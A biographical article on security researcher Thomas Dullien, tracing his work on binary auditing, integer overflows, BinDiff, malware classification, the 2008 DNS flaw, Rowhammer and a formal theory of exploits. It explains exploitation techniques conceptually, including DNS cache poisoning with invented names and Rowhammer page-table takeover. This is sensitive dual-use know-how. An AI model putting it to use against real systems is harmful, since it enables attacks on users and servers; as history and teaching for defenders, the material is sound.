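# Thomas Dullien (Halvar Flake): career and work, from reverse engineering to zynamics, Project Zero, optimyze and OpenAI

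## Early work on finding and exploiting software flaws, 2000 to 2003

Thomas Dullien is a German mathematician and security researcher, better known in his field as Halvar Flake. Friends gave him that name in his teens, after a burly Viking chief in a children's cartoon. In 2004 he started the company that became zynamics, which built tools for analysing and comparing programs. Google bought it in 2011, and he worked at Google for most of the next eight years, including 2016 to 2018 in its security research team, Project Zero. In 2019 he co-founded optimyze, whose software showed companies which code was using up their servers' processor time. Elastic bought optimyze in 2021. In August 2026 he was reported to be joining OpenAI.

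Dullien told the news site Dark Reading (2008) that he did no security work until 1999, when he realised that his skills in getting around copy protection would also let him find security flaws. He published under the handle Halvar Flake because the work meant breaking software licence terms and was "legally risky", he later said on Intel's podcast InTechnology. He kept the two names apart for a while. In June 2002, replying under his real name on the Bugtraq mailing list in *Re: Windows Buffer Overflows* (2002), he wrote that he was not sure whether Halvar Flake had spoken about the same issue the previous autumn.

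Much of the record of these years comes from a single source, an annotated list of talks that Dullien compiled long afterwards from memory and whatever traces he could find. Conference archives still hold slides or abstracts for several of the talks, and these mostly support his account.

### Binaries, flaws and graphs

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Vendors of commercial software usually ship only the binary. A disassembler turns its bytes back into readable instructions. For example, it turns the three bytes 83 C0 01 into `add eax, 1`, an instruction to add one to a number. It can't recover the programmer's comments or, usually, the names. Reverse engineering means working out from these instructions what the program does. For example, a function that steps through memory until it meets a zero byte and returns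 the number of steps measures the length of a text.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security rules. Suppose a server copies a user name into a 64-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) without checking its length. An 80-byte name then overwrites the 16 bytes after the buffer. This unintended change to the program's data is called memory corruption. If those 16 bytes include the address where the program will continue, the sender can choose what runs next, and a name built to do this is called an exploit.

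A control-flow graph shows one function as blocks of instructions, with links for the possible jumps between them. A function with a single if/else has four blocks (the test, the two alternatives and the code after them) and four links. A call graph shows a whole program, with functions as points and calls as arrows between them. If `main` calls `read_file` and `print_total`, two arrows leave `main`.

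### Scripts that search for misused functions

Dullien gave his first conference talk at Black Hat, a security conference, in Amsterdam in 2000. He told Dark Reading that he and a friend from Sri Lanka could not afford the flights to meet, so both offered talks to the same conference. He presented scripts for IDA, a widely used disassembler, that searched binaries for common programming mistakes.

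The format-string flaw shows how such a script can work. In the language C, `printf("%s", name)` prints a name. The first argument is a template called the format string, and each marker in it, such as `%s`, stands for one further argument. A careless programmer writes `printf(name)` instead. The result looks the same until a user enters a name that contains markers. The function then reads whatever lies next on the stack, the memory area where functions keep their arguments and local data, as if it were an argument. Most markers print what they find there, which leaks the contents of memory. The marker `%n` writes a number into memory, so an attacker can also use the flaw to corrupt memory.

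The mistake can be detected in the binary. On the 32-bit processors of the time, the calling code put each of these arguments on the stack as four bytes and afterwards moved the stack pointer back by the same amount. This adjustment is eight bytes after the correct call above and four after the faulty one. A script can check the adjustment for every call to `printf` and list the calls with too few arguments. Some of these will be harmless, since `printf("hello")` also has only one argument, so somebody still has to check whether the format string is fixed. The method is also unreliable when a compiler delays the adjustment and makes one for several calls together.

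*Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, by the hacker group team teso, refers readers who have only a binary to Dullien's "excellent binary auditing speech" for the method. Dullien also gave talks with scut, a member of the group, in Berlin in 2000 and at the HAL camp in 2001, though his own list is this report's only source for them. Foster and Wagner (2001), at Berkeley, described a system that finds format-string flaws in C source code by inferring types, and reported few false alarms in almost all their tests. Dullien published no comparable error rate, but his scripts worked without source code.

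Black Hat (2001) noted in its abstract for Dullien's February 2001 talk that most firewalls and many fast web servers were still closed-source, and promised that he would use the techniques from the talk to find a "yet-undiscovered format string bug in a major web server". In his own list, Dullien identifies the server as iPlanet, formerly Netscape Enterprise, and gives a second case for the Las Vegas conference that summer, in the management console of Check Point's firewall. The abstract is good evidence for the first find because Black Hat announced it in advance.

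### Heap corruption in Windows

In November 2001 Dullien returned to Amsterdam to give a talk on what he called third-generation exploits. It concerned the heap, the area from which a program takes memory in pieces of varying size while it runs. The software that allocates these pieces keeps its records there too, often right beside the data. An attacker who writes past the end of one piece can therefore falsify the records, and when the software later uses them, it may write a value the attacker chose to an address the attacker chose. The attacker can then change the variables on which a program's decisions depend, without overflowing the stack.

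The Register's *Meet the future of Windows security exploits* (2001) covered the talk, noting that people had already used and documented such techniques on Unix-like systems and that the work was valuable because it showed the risk on Windows. David Litchfield, a prominent finder of Windows flaws, also saw its contribution as specific to Windows. In *Windows Heap Overflows* he wrote that heap overflows were poorly documented on Windows, "though Halvar Flake's Third Generation Exploits paper covered the key concepts."

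The talk also covered how to make exploits more reliable. An exploit has to know where certain data is in memory, and the location differs between versions of Windows. Dullien proposed making the target program start a large number of threads (parallel strands of execution) so that a useful data structure would appear at a predictable address. He said this gave 80 to 90 per cent reliability across versions and updates, but The Register, which reported the figure, did not say how he had measured it.

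### Integer overflow before a memory allocation

By July 2002 Dullien was working for Black Hat's consulting arm, as its "primary reverse engineer" according to a company press release, Black Hat (2002). At that summer's conference in Las Vegas he presented *Professional Source Code Auditing* (2002) with Mark Dowd, Nishad Herath, Neel Mehta and Chris Spencer. Dullien remembers it as one of his favourite talks. It ended with a quiz in which the speakers showed flawed code on slides and privately told whoever spotted the flaw which product it came from.

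The main technical matter, by his account, was integer overflow before a memory allocation. A program often learns from its input how many items will follow, multiplies that number by the size of one item and reserves that much memory. A 32-bit number can hold values only up to 2^32 − 1, and anything larger wraps around, leaving the remainder after division by 2^32. Take items of 8 bytes and an input that announces 2^29 + 1 of them:

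(2^29 + 1) × 8 = 2^32 + 8, which a 32-bit number stores as 8.

The program reserves 8 bytes, enough for one item, and then prepares to copy in 536,870,913 items. The second item lands outside the buffer. Copying all of them would write more than four gigabytes and crash the program, so an attacker also needs either something that stops the copying early or a way to exploit the overflow before the crash.

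On 1 August 2002, during the conference, the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports, published a real case, *Integer overflow in xdr_array() function when deserializing the XDR stream* (2002). The function decodes lists that one computer sends to another, and it came from a Sun library that many vendors had copied into their own products. It multiplied the count by the item size exactly as above. It compared the count with a maximum but did not check whether the product would fit. The repair for the GNU C library added a condition that rejects any count larger than the highest 32-bit value divided by the item size. This division cannot overflow. For 8-byte items the limit is 2^29 − 1, so the repaired function rejects the count in the example.

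MIT, whose Kerberos login system contained the flawed code, thanked Dowd's employer, Internet Security Systems, for the discovery. Five weeks earlier, the company's advisory *OpenSSH Remote Challenge Vulnerability* (2002) had credited Dowd with a serious flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH and announced the Las Vegas talk. CERT/CC confirmed that the OpenSSH flaw was also an integer overflow, in the handling of the number of responses during login.

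Dullien calls the talk "one of the first public discussions" of the problem, which he says attackers had known about for some time. The dates of two later articles are consistent with this. The hacker magazine Phrack published *Basic Integer Overflows* (2002) at the end of December, five months after the talk. Michael Howard of Microsoft wrote in *Reviewing Code for Integer Manipulation Vulnerabilities* (2003) that very few people had heard of such attacks a couple of years before, "and now it seems there's a new one every few days." The articles don't establish who discussed the problem publicly first, and Dullien doesn't claim that he did.

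### Graphs for testing and for comparing programs

Alongside the auditing work, Dullien gave a talk on drawing programs as graphs. His slides for *Graph-Based Binary Analysis* (2002) explain how to draw a function from its disassembly by following the instructions downwards, splitting the path at every jump within the function, and continuing until no path leads any further. Microsoft's compiled code caused trouble because Microsoft moved rarely used parts of a function, such as error handling, to a distant place in the file, and IDA's own graph feature could not handle a function in several pieces.

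Much of the talk was about helping a tired human reader. One technique was to colour the blocks already understood and then remove them, so the reader could see the remaining work shrink. Another followed a pointer through the code and collected every offset the program added to it. These offsets show the minimum size of a record, which someone looking for overflows needs to know. For example, if the code reads four bytes at offset 60 from the start of a record, the record must be at least 64 bytes long.

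The proposal that looks most interesting now concerned fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs. Dullien compared it to shooting bats in a dark apartment. If the generated messages deviate slightly from the protocol, the program may reject them all at the first check, and the tester won't know that the code behind it never ran. Dullien proposed drawing the program's control-flow graph, using a debugger to set a breakpoint (a marker that halts the program when it gets there) on each block, running the fuzzer and colouring the blocks it reached. A large uncoloured region behind one check shows the tester what to change in the generator. Testers can also compare fuzzing tools by the share of blocks each one reaches.

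Dullien now says that this "may have been one of the earlier mentions" of using coverage to improve fuzzers. His caution is justified, because the general idea was older than 2002. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin had introduced fuzzing around 1990, using random input without coverage feedback, but during the 1990s software testing researchers were already using measured coverage to guide the automatic generation of test inputs, sometimes with genetic algorithms. Dullien described a version for security testers with a binary and a debugger, and he is clear that a person had to look at the colours and rewrite the fuzzer. AFL, which made the method standard after its release in 2013, automates that step by keeping each input that reaches something new and varying it further. With either version, a test can reach faulty code without exposing the fault. For example, a test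 that sends a list of five items reaches the faulty multiplication in `xdr_array()` and colours its block, but doesn't cause an error.

In 2003 Dullien also used the graphs to recognise the same function in two different binaries. Existing tools looked for matching byte patterns. He noted in his slides for *More fun with Graphs* (2003) that changing a few lines of source can make the compiler choose other registers and move blocks around, so that the two files hardly resemble each other byte for byte. But the graph of an unchanged function mostly keeps its shape. Testing whether two graphs are identical takes a lot of computation, so he compared only the number of blocks, links between blocks, and calls to other functions. A function with 5 blocks, 6 links and 6 calls gets the signature 5/6/6.

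To compare a program before and after a security update, his method computes these signatures for every function in both files. A signature that occurs exactly once in each file gives a reliable pair. The method then follows the calls made by each matched pair, since the functions they call are likely to match as well. Functions left unmatched may be the ones the vendor changed. The extra condition in the `xdr_array()` repair would normally compile to one more block and two more links, turning a 5/6/6 into a 6/8/6. If the repair had only enlarged a buffer, all three counts would have stayed the same and the method would have missed it. The slides describe this weakness and also note that very small functions all look alike.

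Dullien had a practical reason for wanting this. On the same slides, he complained that vendors played down their flaws, describing one that gave attackers control as only a crash risk, and that they hid security fixes among routine changes. Comparing the two binaries shows both customers and attackers what a vendor has fixed.

The second half of the talk returned to a gap in the first scripts, which searched for misused library functions and so missed copying loops that programmers had written themselves. Dullien suspected that Microsoft's auditors had missed these loops too. He found loops using dominance, a standard concept in graph theory. One block of code dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second block passes through the first, and a jump from a block back to one that dominates it forms a loop. He then discarded loops that write nothing to memory,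 always write to the same place, or run a fixed number of times. By his figures, this left about a dozen loops to read by hand in a binary of several megabytes, though he did not say how many dangerous loops the filters had discarded.

In his list, Dullien describes this as apparently his first talk on what became BinDiff, the comparison tool he would soon sell, and concludes that he must have started work on it well before autumn 2003, the date he had remembered. That date may be closer to the truth than he thinks. In one slide he asks how Microsoft could have missed a flaw in DCOM, a Windows component. Microsoft published its fix for that flaw in July 2003, so this version of the slides is very unlikely to predate that summer. But he judges from a video that his Black Hat Europe talk of the same year was largely identical, and if that talk came first, he did start earlier.

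## zynamics and the comparison of programs, 2004 to 2011

Dullien started a company in spring 2004 to sell this comparison method and other tools for reading binaries. It was based in Bochum and traded as SABRE Security until 2007, when it became zynamics. It took no venture capital and grew to about a dozen people. In *Wow*, a 2011 blog post, Dullien wrote that the only business plan he ever made was "a half-baked attempt made with wizard software", and that the company beat its forecasts mostly because he was a pessimistic planner. In *Google adds zynamics to its security capabilities*, the 451 Group analysts Nather and Kolada put the company's 2008 revenue at just over half a million dollars and noted that it was profitable.

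At Black Hat in the summer of 2004, Dullien presented BinDiff and an early form of BinNavi, a workbench for reading programs as graphs. He also had ideas for BinAudit, which would have analysed binaries for flaws, but he says the company never got around to building it.

### How BinDiff pairs functions

Dullien published the method in *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004), under the name Halvar Flake. The Dortmund university repository lists the paper in the proceedings of DIMVA, a conference on detecting intrusions and malware held in Dortmund on 6 and 7 July that year.

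The paper develops the method from his 2003 slides. BinDiff first cleans up the control-flow graphs, because Microsoft's linker often split one block into several and joined the pieces with jumps. As in the slides, it then pairs the functions whose counts of blocks, links and calls are unique in both files. This first round finds only a small share of the pairs, mostly among large functions.

The next rounds use the call graph. For each pair already found, BinDiff lists the functions that the old version calls and those that the new version calls, then repeats the test within those two lists. A combination of three numbers that recurs across the whole program may be unique among a handful of functions. BinDiff does the same for each new pair until it finds no more.

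Suppose a function copies a name into a buffer and has the numbers (5, 6, 2). A patch adds a length check and a call that reports an error if the name is too long. The check splits an existing block in two and the error report is a new block, so the function gains two blocks. It also gains three links: one between the halves of the split block, one to the error report and one from there to the end of the function. With the extra call, its numbers become (7, 9, 3).

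| Function | Before the patch | After the patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | (14, 20, 3) | (14, 20, 3) | paired in the first round |
| Small helper | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | paired among the caller's three functions |
| Larger helper | (12, 17, 5) | (12, 17, 5) | paired among the caller's three functions |
| Name copier | (5, 6, 2) | (7, 9, 3) | left over on both sides |

Hundreds of functions in the program may have the numbers (1, 0, 0), but only one of the three functions the caller uses has them. The name copier is the only function left over in either list, so the analyst looks there for the fix.

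### What Rolf Rolles and the 2005 paper added

In the 2004 version, the analyst had to pair the leftover functions and find the changes inside them by hand. *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects*, which Dullien published with fellow reverse engineer Rolf Rolles in 2005, extended the matching from functions to blocks and then to single instructions. Dullien credits Rolles with a few critical ideas that greatly improved block matching.

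They also relaxed the test for matching functions. BinDiff now treats the three numbers as a point in space and picks the nearest candidate, unless another is equally near. The old name copier is √(2² + 3² + 1²), or about 3.7, from the new one. The small helper is about 7.5 away and the larger helper about 13.4, so BinDiff pairs the two versions of the copier although they differ. It also follows calls both from callers to the functions they call and from functions to their callers.

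To match blocks within a pair of functions, BinDiff describes each block by its shortest distance from the entry, its shortest distance to an exit and the number of calls it makes. A new block usually changes only one of the two distances for the blocks around it. When BinDiff moves from a matched pair of blocks to their neighbours, it corrects for any difference in distances already found in that pair. In the example, the second half of the split block and the error report should be left unmatched.

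The paper also describes a way to recognise code that a compiler has only reordered. It assigns a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiplies the primes. If `mov` is 3 and `add` is 5, then `mov, add, mov` and `mov, mov, add` both give 45, while a block with a different mix of instructions gives a different product. For speed, BinDiff keeps only the last 64 bits of the product, so two different blocks can occasionally get the same value. Dullien and Rolles call the method "definitely safe" for sequences of fewer than 14 instructions drawn from 100 types. Their formula doesn't support that wording, because at 13 instructions it only limits the risk of a false match to about 0.6. The product is certain to fit into 64 bits only up to seven instructions. However, they describe the formula as very rough, and the real risk is probably tiny.

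### Tests on security updates

The first test in the 2004 paper compared old and new versions of two Windows libraries. BinDiff took under five seconds to pair 100 functions in `msgsvc.dll`, which had 134 functions in the old version and 129 in the new. It took about three minutes to pair 1,522 functions in `wininet.dll`, which had 2,310 in the old version and 2,321 in the new. Dullien reported that he had never seen the method mark an unchanged function as changed. But about a third of the functions in `wininet.dll` were left unpaired, and he doesn't say how many of those had really changed.

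The next test followed a British agency's warning about flaws in many products that handle H.323, a standard for internet calls. Microsoft fixed its firewall, ISA Server, without publishing details. Dullien compared the old and new versions of the affected library and found 11 functions in the old one and 8 in the new one that had no match in the other. Three of these were the same in both versions except for a new check that a number from the incoming message was below 129. The old code had passed this number unchecked to a function in a shared library, which used it to calculate how much memory to reserve. A large number made the calculation overflow, as in `xdr_array()`.

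Microsoft had put the check in the calling program and left the shared library alone, so every other program that called the same function needed its own check. Dullien searched Windows for such programs and found two that lacked the check, the built-in H.323 library and the conferencing program NetMeeting. Attackers could exploit both over the network, and no patch existed for either. Microsoft fixed them a few months later, after he reported them. The whole analysis took him less than three hours.

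In April 2004 Microsoft patched its library for encrypted web connections, saying only that the flaw was in the handling of PCT, an obsolete protocol. The patch changed more than 20 functions, but only one had a name that suggested a link to PCT. The old version of that function took a string, inverted every character and appended the result to the original. The new version limited the combined length to 32 characters. Dullien understood the flaw within 30 minutes, could redirect the program's execution within five hours, and had a reliable exploit within ten.

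He concluded that the common practice of waiting a week or two before installing an update was "highly dangerous". The two cases support this for attackers as skilled as he was, though they don't show how long an average attacker would have needed. A customer could use the same comparison to judge how urgent an update was, but would then have to test and install it, while an attacker could start on an exploit straight away.

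Malware analysts had a simpler use for BinDiff, which could copy their comments from one version of a program to the next. Dullien and Rolles compared a thoroughly annotated disassembly of one version of the Bagle trojan with an unannotated disassembly of the next. In under 30 seconds, BinDiff paired all but six functions and carried over all but 10 of the 1,524 comments. Only three of the paired functions had changed significantly, so the analyst had nine functions to read.

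### Where the method fails

BinDiff depends on the compiler dividing the program into functions the same way each time. But compilers can inline a function, copying its code into the places that call it. If a new compiler version inlines a function with three callers, that function may disappear from the call graph and the numbers for all three callers change, even though the source is unchanged. Dullien and Rolles mention the problem in a footnote and leave it for later study.

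Todd Sabin had published a different method shortly before the 2004 paper. He started at the points where a program begins to run and matched blocks by comparing their instructions. This method detects an enlarged buffer, which BinDiff's three numbers miss, and Dullien called it clearly superior for such changes. It also marks 3 to 5 per cent of instructions as changed between two versions, or several thousand places to check in a program of 100,000 instructions. Dullien argued that fixes which change only a constant were very rare, but gave no figures.

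Another weakness is that BinDiff matches one pair at a time and then relies on that match, so an early mistake can spread to the neighbours. Martial Bourquin, Andy King and Edward Robbins addressed this in BinSlayer (2013) by combining BinDiff's procedure with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total difference. They reported more accurate matches and also obtained a measure of two programs' overall similarity.

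### BinNavi and REIL

BinNavi showed a program as graphs that the user could rearrange, and let several people comment on the same binary. It also offered what Dullien calls differential debugging, which compares recordings of which code runs. For example, to find the code that handles a login, an analyst can record which blocks a server runs without a login and then with one, and remove the blocks in the first list from the second.

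Analysing programs for different processors is harder, because each processor has its own instructions, many of which do several things at once. On an Intel processor, for example, `add eax, 1` also sets several flags, including one that records whether the result was zero. BinNavi translates each instruction into REIL, an intermediate language with only 17 kinds of simple step, each of which has one effect. An analysis written for REIL can therefore work for any processor that has a REIL translator.

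Dullien and Sebastian Porst presented REIL at the CanSecWest conference in 2009. Dullien's 2003 slides described a forerunner that relied on IDA to work out how each function used the stack. IDA sometimes got this wrong, and he learned that the translation shouldn't depend on that analysis.

Tim Kornau used the idea in a 2009 thesis, supervised by Dullien, on attacks against ARM processors. When a system blocks an attacker's code from running, the attacker can string together short pieces of the program's own code, known as gadgets. Kornau searched for gadgets in the translated code and accepted any piece that ended in a jump the attacker could control, while others had looked only for function returns. In 2010 he, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Dullien published a processor-independent gadget search.

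### VxClass

The Bagle test showed that two versions of a trojan share most of their functions. VxClass applied this to large collections of malware, comparing the samples and grouping those that shared code into families, so that an analyst could see whether a new file was a variant of known malware. Dullien developed it with Ero Carrera, who joined him from the antivirus company F-Secure. The two had met at a conference in Helsinki in 2005.

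VxClass won the first German IT Security Prize, worth 100,000 euros, in 2006. F-Secure named both developers when it congratulated its former employee, but *Deutscher IT-Sicherheitspreis* (2012), a brochure from the Horst Görtz-Stiftung, which funds the prize, names only Dullien.

VxClass could also generate signatures, the byte patterns by which an antivirus program recognises a file. Christian Blichmann developed the method, which used byte sequences common to a whole malware family, in a 2008 thesis at the company. The signatures were much longer than necessary, and Dullien realised that a defender could split one into several fragments and put only some of them into the antivirus product. If malware authors then changed their code to avoid those fragments, the others would still match, and the defender would know that somebody was evading detection.

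### The DNS guess of July 2008

DNS, the domain name system, translates names such as gmx.net into the numerical addresses of servers. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky of the security firm IOActive found a fast way to plant false addresses in it. He persuaded software makers to release patches together on 8 July, and asked other researchers not to speculate about the details before his Black Hat talk on 6 August.

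In a blog post of 13 July 2008, Dullien told DNS operators to patch but ranked the flaw below the earlier remote exploits for OpenSSH and OpenSSL, and wrote that "the net has survived much worse". He admitted that his calm might be that of a Russian roulette player who has won four games.

On 21 July he published a guess at the flaw and also sent it to a mailing list as *DNS Speculation* (2008). A DNS server that doesn't know an address asks other servers and accepts the first answer with the right transaction number, one of 65,536 possible values. An attacker can send forged answers with guessed numbers, but if the genuine answer arrives first, the server stores it and stops asking for a while. In the attack Dullien described, the attacker avoids this wait by requesting invented names, such as www.ulam00001.com and www.ulam00002.com, each of which gives another chance to guess. Every forged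 answer also contains a false address for ns.gmx.net, the server responsible for gmx.net. Once a guess is right, the attacked server stores that address, and the attacker can choose where people looking for gmx.net are sent.

If 100 forged answers arrive before each genuine one, the attacker has about a 0.15 per cent chance of succeeding with each name, and an even chance of having succeeded after about 450 names. Kaminsky could carry out the attack in under ten seconds, according to *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008).

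Dullien wrote that his guess was "almost certainly wrong". Alexander Sotirov, another security researcher, judged in *DNS "leak"* (2008) that it was 95 per cent right. The one mistake was in the invented names. The attacker has to invent names within gmx.net, because servers ignore extra addresses outside the domain in question.

The same day, the security firm Matasano published a post confirming that Dullien had found the flaw and explaining it in full. Kaminsky had briefed Matasano's principal, Thomas Ptacek, in confidence. Ptacek took the post down and apologised, but copies were already circulating. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, thought that somebody had mistakenly published a text meant for August. The US government's computer emergency team urged businesses to patch at once. Kaminsky told SC Magazine that customers were at more risk than two days earlier, and that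 the 13 days he had got were "more than I probably deserved" (iTnews, *DNS flaw details heighten urgency to patch*).

Dullien objected to asking everybody else to keep quiet, but not to the coordinated patches or to Kaminsky withholding the details. In his example, a person with some security background needs N days to work out the flaw, and a clever criminal with money at stake needs a quarter of that. A 30-day silence then protects people only if N is more than 120. If N is 4, the criminal has the flaw after one day. He argued that as long as nobody tries in public, nobody knows N, and people feel safer than they are.

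Dullien's own attempt is fair evidence that N was small, since he had done almost no work on network protocols and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. But the argument only deals with the cleverest attackers. Silence also holds back the many who would never have solved the problem, and a public guess gives them much of the solution. Metzger (2008), in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, agreed that others can work out whatever one person has worked out, but still thought it good to have had a couple of extra weeks to patch. A reader of the mailing list who signed as Parity blamed Matasano, because until its post only Kaminsky and the people he had briefed could know whether Dullien had found the same attack. Sotirov disagreed. He thought everyone had to treat the flaw as public, because 95 per cent of the attack was in the open and the rest was easy to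 guess.

The patches made servers send each query from a random port, so an attacker had to guess a second number as well as the first. Comparing the binaries with BinDiff would have revealed this defence but not the trick with invented names, because experts had recommended random ports for years against forged answers in general. The defence was also incomplete. Evgeniy Polyakov, a Linux developer, planted a false address in a patched server in less than ten hours over a fast local network.

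### The sale to Google

Google's purchase of zynamics became public on 1 March 2011. The companies did not disclose the price (The Register, *Google buys malware analysis and reverse engineering firm Zynamics*, 2011). The whole team, nine people by Dullien's count, moved to Google.

Dullien gave his reasons in *Wow*. The problems the company wanted to solve had grown much faster than its resources, and he was spending more and more time on management and sales so that his staff could do the technical work he loved. Google had the computers he lacked and a similar engineering culture. He wrote that Google's interest had surprised him because zynamics had little to do with the web.

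A Google spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company hoped the team's "tools and skills in fighting malware will help us better protect Google's users" (*Google Acquires Malware Analysis Tools Provider, Zynamics*). Nather and Kolada guessed that Google would check its advertisements and Android apps for malware. Google had removed 21 apps from the Android market for security reasons that same day.

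A later explanation is that Google bought zynamics in response to attacks by the Chinese state. This is plausible, because Google had disclosed a break-in from China, now known as Operation Aurora, in January 2010 and had good reason to want malware analysts. But neither Dullien's announcement nor the analysts' note, both from 2011, mentions China or the break-in. Much later, Google named Project Zero as a team it launched in response to Aurora.

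Dullien says Google bought the company for its VxClass technology, which fits the spokesperson's remark about malware. He says parts of it survive inside Google "in heavily mutated form". In 2017 Cisco's security group Talos built its own version of Blichmann's signature method. BinCrowd, a server analysts used to exchange function names and comments, is defunct, but IDA now includes a similar service.

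BinNavi fell into disrepair because Google could not justify developing a reverse engineering workbench. Google eventually published its source code, except for a graph component that belonged to someone else. After the US National Security Agency released its own workbench, Ghidra, for free in 2019, Dullien saw little point in repairing BinNavi, though he still misses it. BinDiff lasted best, and reverse engineers use its name as a verb. Google made it free in 2016 and published its source code in 2023.

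## Google, Rowhammer and a theory of exploits, 2011 to 2018

After the sale of zynamics, Dullien spent about five years integrating its team and technology into Google. In 2015 he received the lifetime achievement award of the Pwnies, annual prizes given by security researchers. He then took a sabbatical, and from 2016 to the end of 2018 he worked in Project Zero. The dates come from Dullien's own list.

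Project Zero searches for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and hardware, including other companies' products. It reports each one to the vendor and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details.

### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program reads the same row many thousands of times in quick succession, cells in nearby rows can lose their charge before the chip refreshes them, and some of their bits flip. A program can therefore change memory it has no permission to write to. Yoongu Kim and colleagues published measurements of this fault, known as Rowhammer, in 2014.

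In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Dullien showed on Project Zero's blog how an ordinary program could use Rowhammer to take control of a computer. The program fills much of the memory with page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. It then hammers rows until a bit flips in one of these records. If the altered record gives the program access to one of its own page tables, it can grant itself access to the rest of the memory, including the core of the operating system.

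The two men presented the work at Black Hat that summer, but Dullien says Seaborn "really did 90% of the research work". He names double-sided hammering as his own main contribution. It involves reading the rows on both sides of the target row, which disturbs the target more than reading on one side only. He also proposed filling memory with page tables, then learned that someone else had already suggested it.

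In a 2016 talk in Singapore, Dullien listed what Rowhammer had taught him. Chip makers did not properly analyse how their hardware behaved in the worst case, and owners needed systems they could inspect. He also concluded that the field needed a proper theory of exploitation. Many experts had thought random bit flips were useless to an attacker, and they could test that belief only by trying to build an exploit.

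### From a keynote to a definition

Dullien had sketched such a theory in his 2011 keynote at the Infiltrate conference in Miami. He took the term "weird machine" from an informal lecture by Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk, where it meant a machine that attackers find inside their target and program with crafted input. A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes the change of view behind the term, from blaming exploits on a programmer's error to seeing them as a reuse of the target's own mechanisms.

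One of Dullien's points in the keynote was that "infoleaks are made, not found". Operating systems had begun to load programs at random addresses, so attackers needed a way to learn an address. Dullien argued that an attacker who can already corrupt memory can often make the program reveal one, without the second flaw that many people thought was necessary.

He also criticised academic papers on generating exploits automatically. Their tools calculated an input that satisfied every condition along a chosen path through the program. But earlier input may have left the program in a state from which it can't take that path. Dullien admits he made the same mistake until 2006. His example was a flaw in the mail server Sendmail, which an attacker can trigger only by leading the program through a particular sequence of states.

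The formal version took several more years. In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) studied weird machines in systems that accept a program only with a proof that it is safe. Dullien borrowed Vanegue's idea of two machines that feed each other their output. In his November 2016 slides, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) asked whether "exploit" could be defined in a way that "an old-school computer scientist understands". His paper with the answer appeared online in December 2017 and in print in 2020. He calls it the closest thing he has to a magnum opus.

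### Sane, transitory and weird states

Defining a bug requires saying what the program should have done. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* therefore starts with the intended finite-state machine, the states and transitions that the developer had in mind. The actual program emulates this machine on a general-purpose processor, which can be in far more states.

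Take a traffic light that stores its colour as a number from 0 to 255, with 1 for red, 2 for amber and 3 for green. At each step the program adds one, and if the result is 4 it goes back to 1. The paper's definitions divide the processor's states into three kinds:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Here these are the states with 1, 2 or 3.
- A transitory state occurs on the way between two sane states. The program always completes the intended transition from there, whatever input arrives, and produces no output before it does. The 4 that exists for a moment after the addition is an example.
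- A weird state is any other state, such as one in which a fault has set the number to 77.

The program continues from 77, adding one to get 78, which is also meaningless. In a larger program, each further input from the attacker selects which piece of code will work on the corrupted data next. The attacker's input then acts as a program, and the computer that runs it is the weird machine. Nobody designed its instructions, so the attacker has to experiment to find out what they do.

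Exploitation consists of setup, instantiation and programming. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird state, and then sends input that makes it break a security property of the intended machine. The definition does not require the weird machine to be Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation), since an attacker who wants one password does not need that ability. Other researchers often tried to prove Turing-completeness.

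### One flipped bit in two servers

The paper's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A user sends a pair to store it. If the password is already stored, the server instead prints the secret stored with it and deletes the stored pair.

Dullien defines security through a game. The attacker first commits to a strategy, or to a random choice among several. A user then draws a password and a secret at random and stores them, and the attacker may send messages both before and after this. The attacker should obtain the secret with a probability of at most

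(number of attacker messages) / 2^32,

which is no better than guessing passwords. For nine messages this is about 1 in 477 million.

The attacker may now also halt the server once, at any point after the user has stored the pair, and flip any one bit of memory outside the registers. Real attackers rarely have such control, but a server that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones.

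The first version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each pair takes three memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next pair. The attacker stores three pairs, waits for the user to store one, then removes two of his own and adds two new ones. After these seven messages, his pair B is in cells 3 to 5, his pair C is in cells 6 to 8 and the user's pair is in cells 9 to 11. B's address field contains 6, the cell where C begins, and the next free cells start at 12. In this example, C has the password 500 and the secret 77.

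| Moment | Address in B (cell 5) | What the server finds at that address | User's password (cell 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 6 | password 500, secret 77 | unknown |
| After the flip | 7 | password 77, with C's address field as the secret | unknown |
| After the attacker sends 77 | no longer matters | no longer matters | 12 |

The flip turns 6 (binary 110) into 7 (binary 111), so the server looks for a pair one cell too late. It treats 77 as a password, C's address field as a secret, and cell 9, which holds the user's password, as an address field. When the attacker sends 77 as a password, the server prints the supposed secret and releases the three cells. To add them to its list of free cells, it writes 12, the address of the next free cells, into the supposed address field. This overwrites the user's password with a number the attacker knows. When the attacker then sends 12,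 the server prints the user's secret.

The attack takes nine messages and always works. The first seven are the setup, the bit flip instantiates the weird machine, and the last two messages are its program.

The second version keeps the pairs in a flat array, with no addresses. Dullien proves that the flip gives an attacker almost nothing here, because another attacker without the flip can imitate him with at most 10,000 extra messages. If the first attacker flips a bit in a secret of his own, the second can collect that pair and store it again with the changed secret. The server always uses the first free slot, so the second attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and remove them afterwards, which takes up to 9,998 messages. If the first attacker flips a bit in the user's password, he knows the new password no better than the old one.

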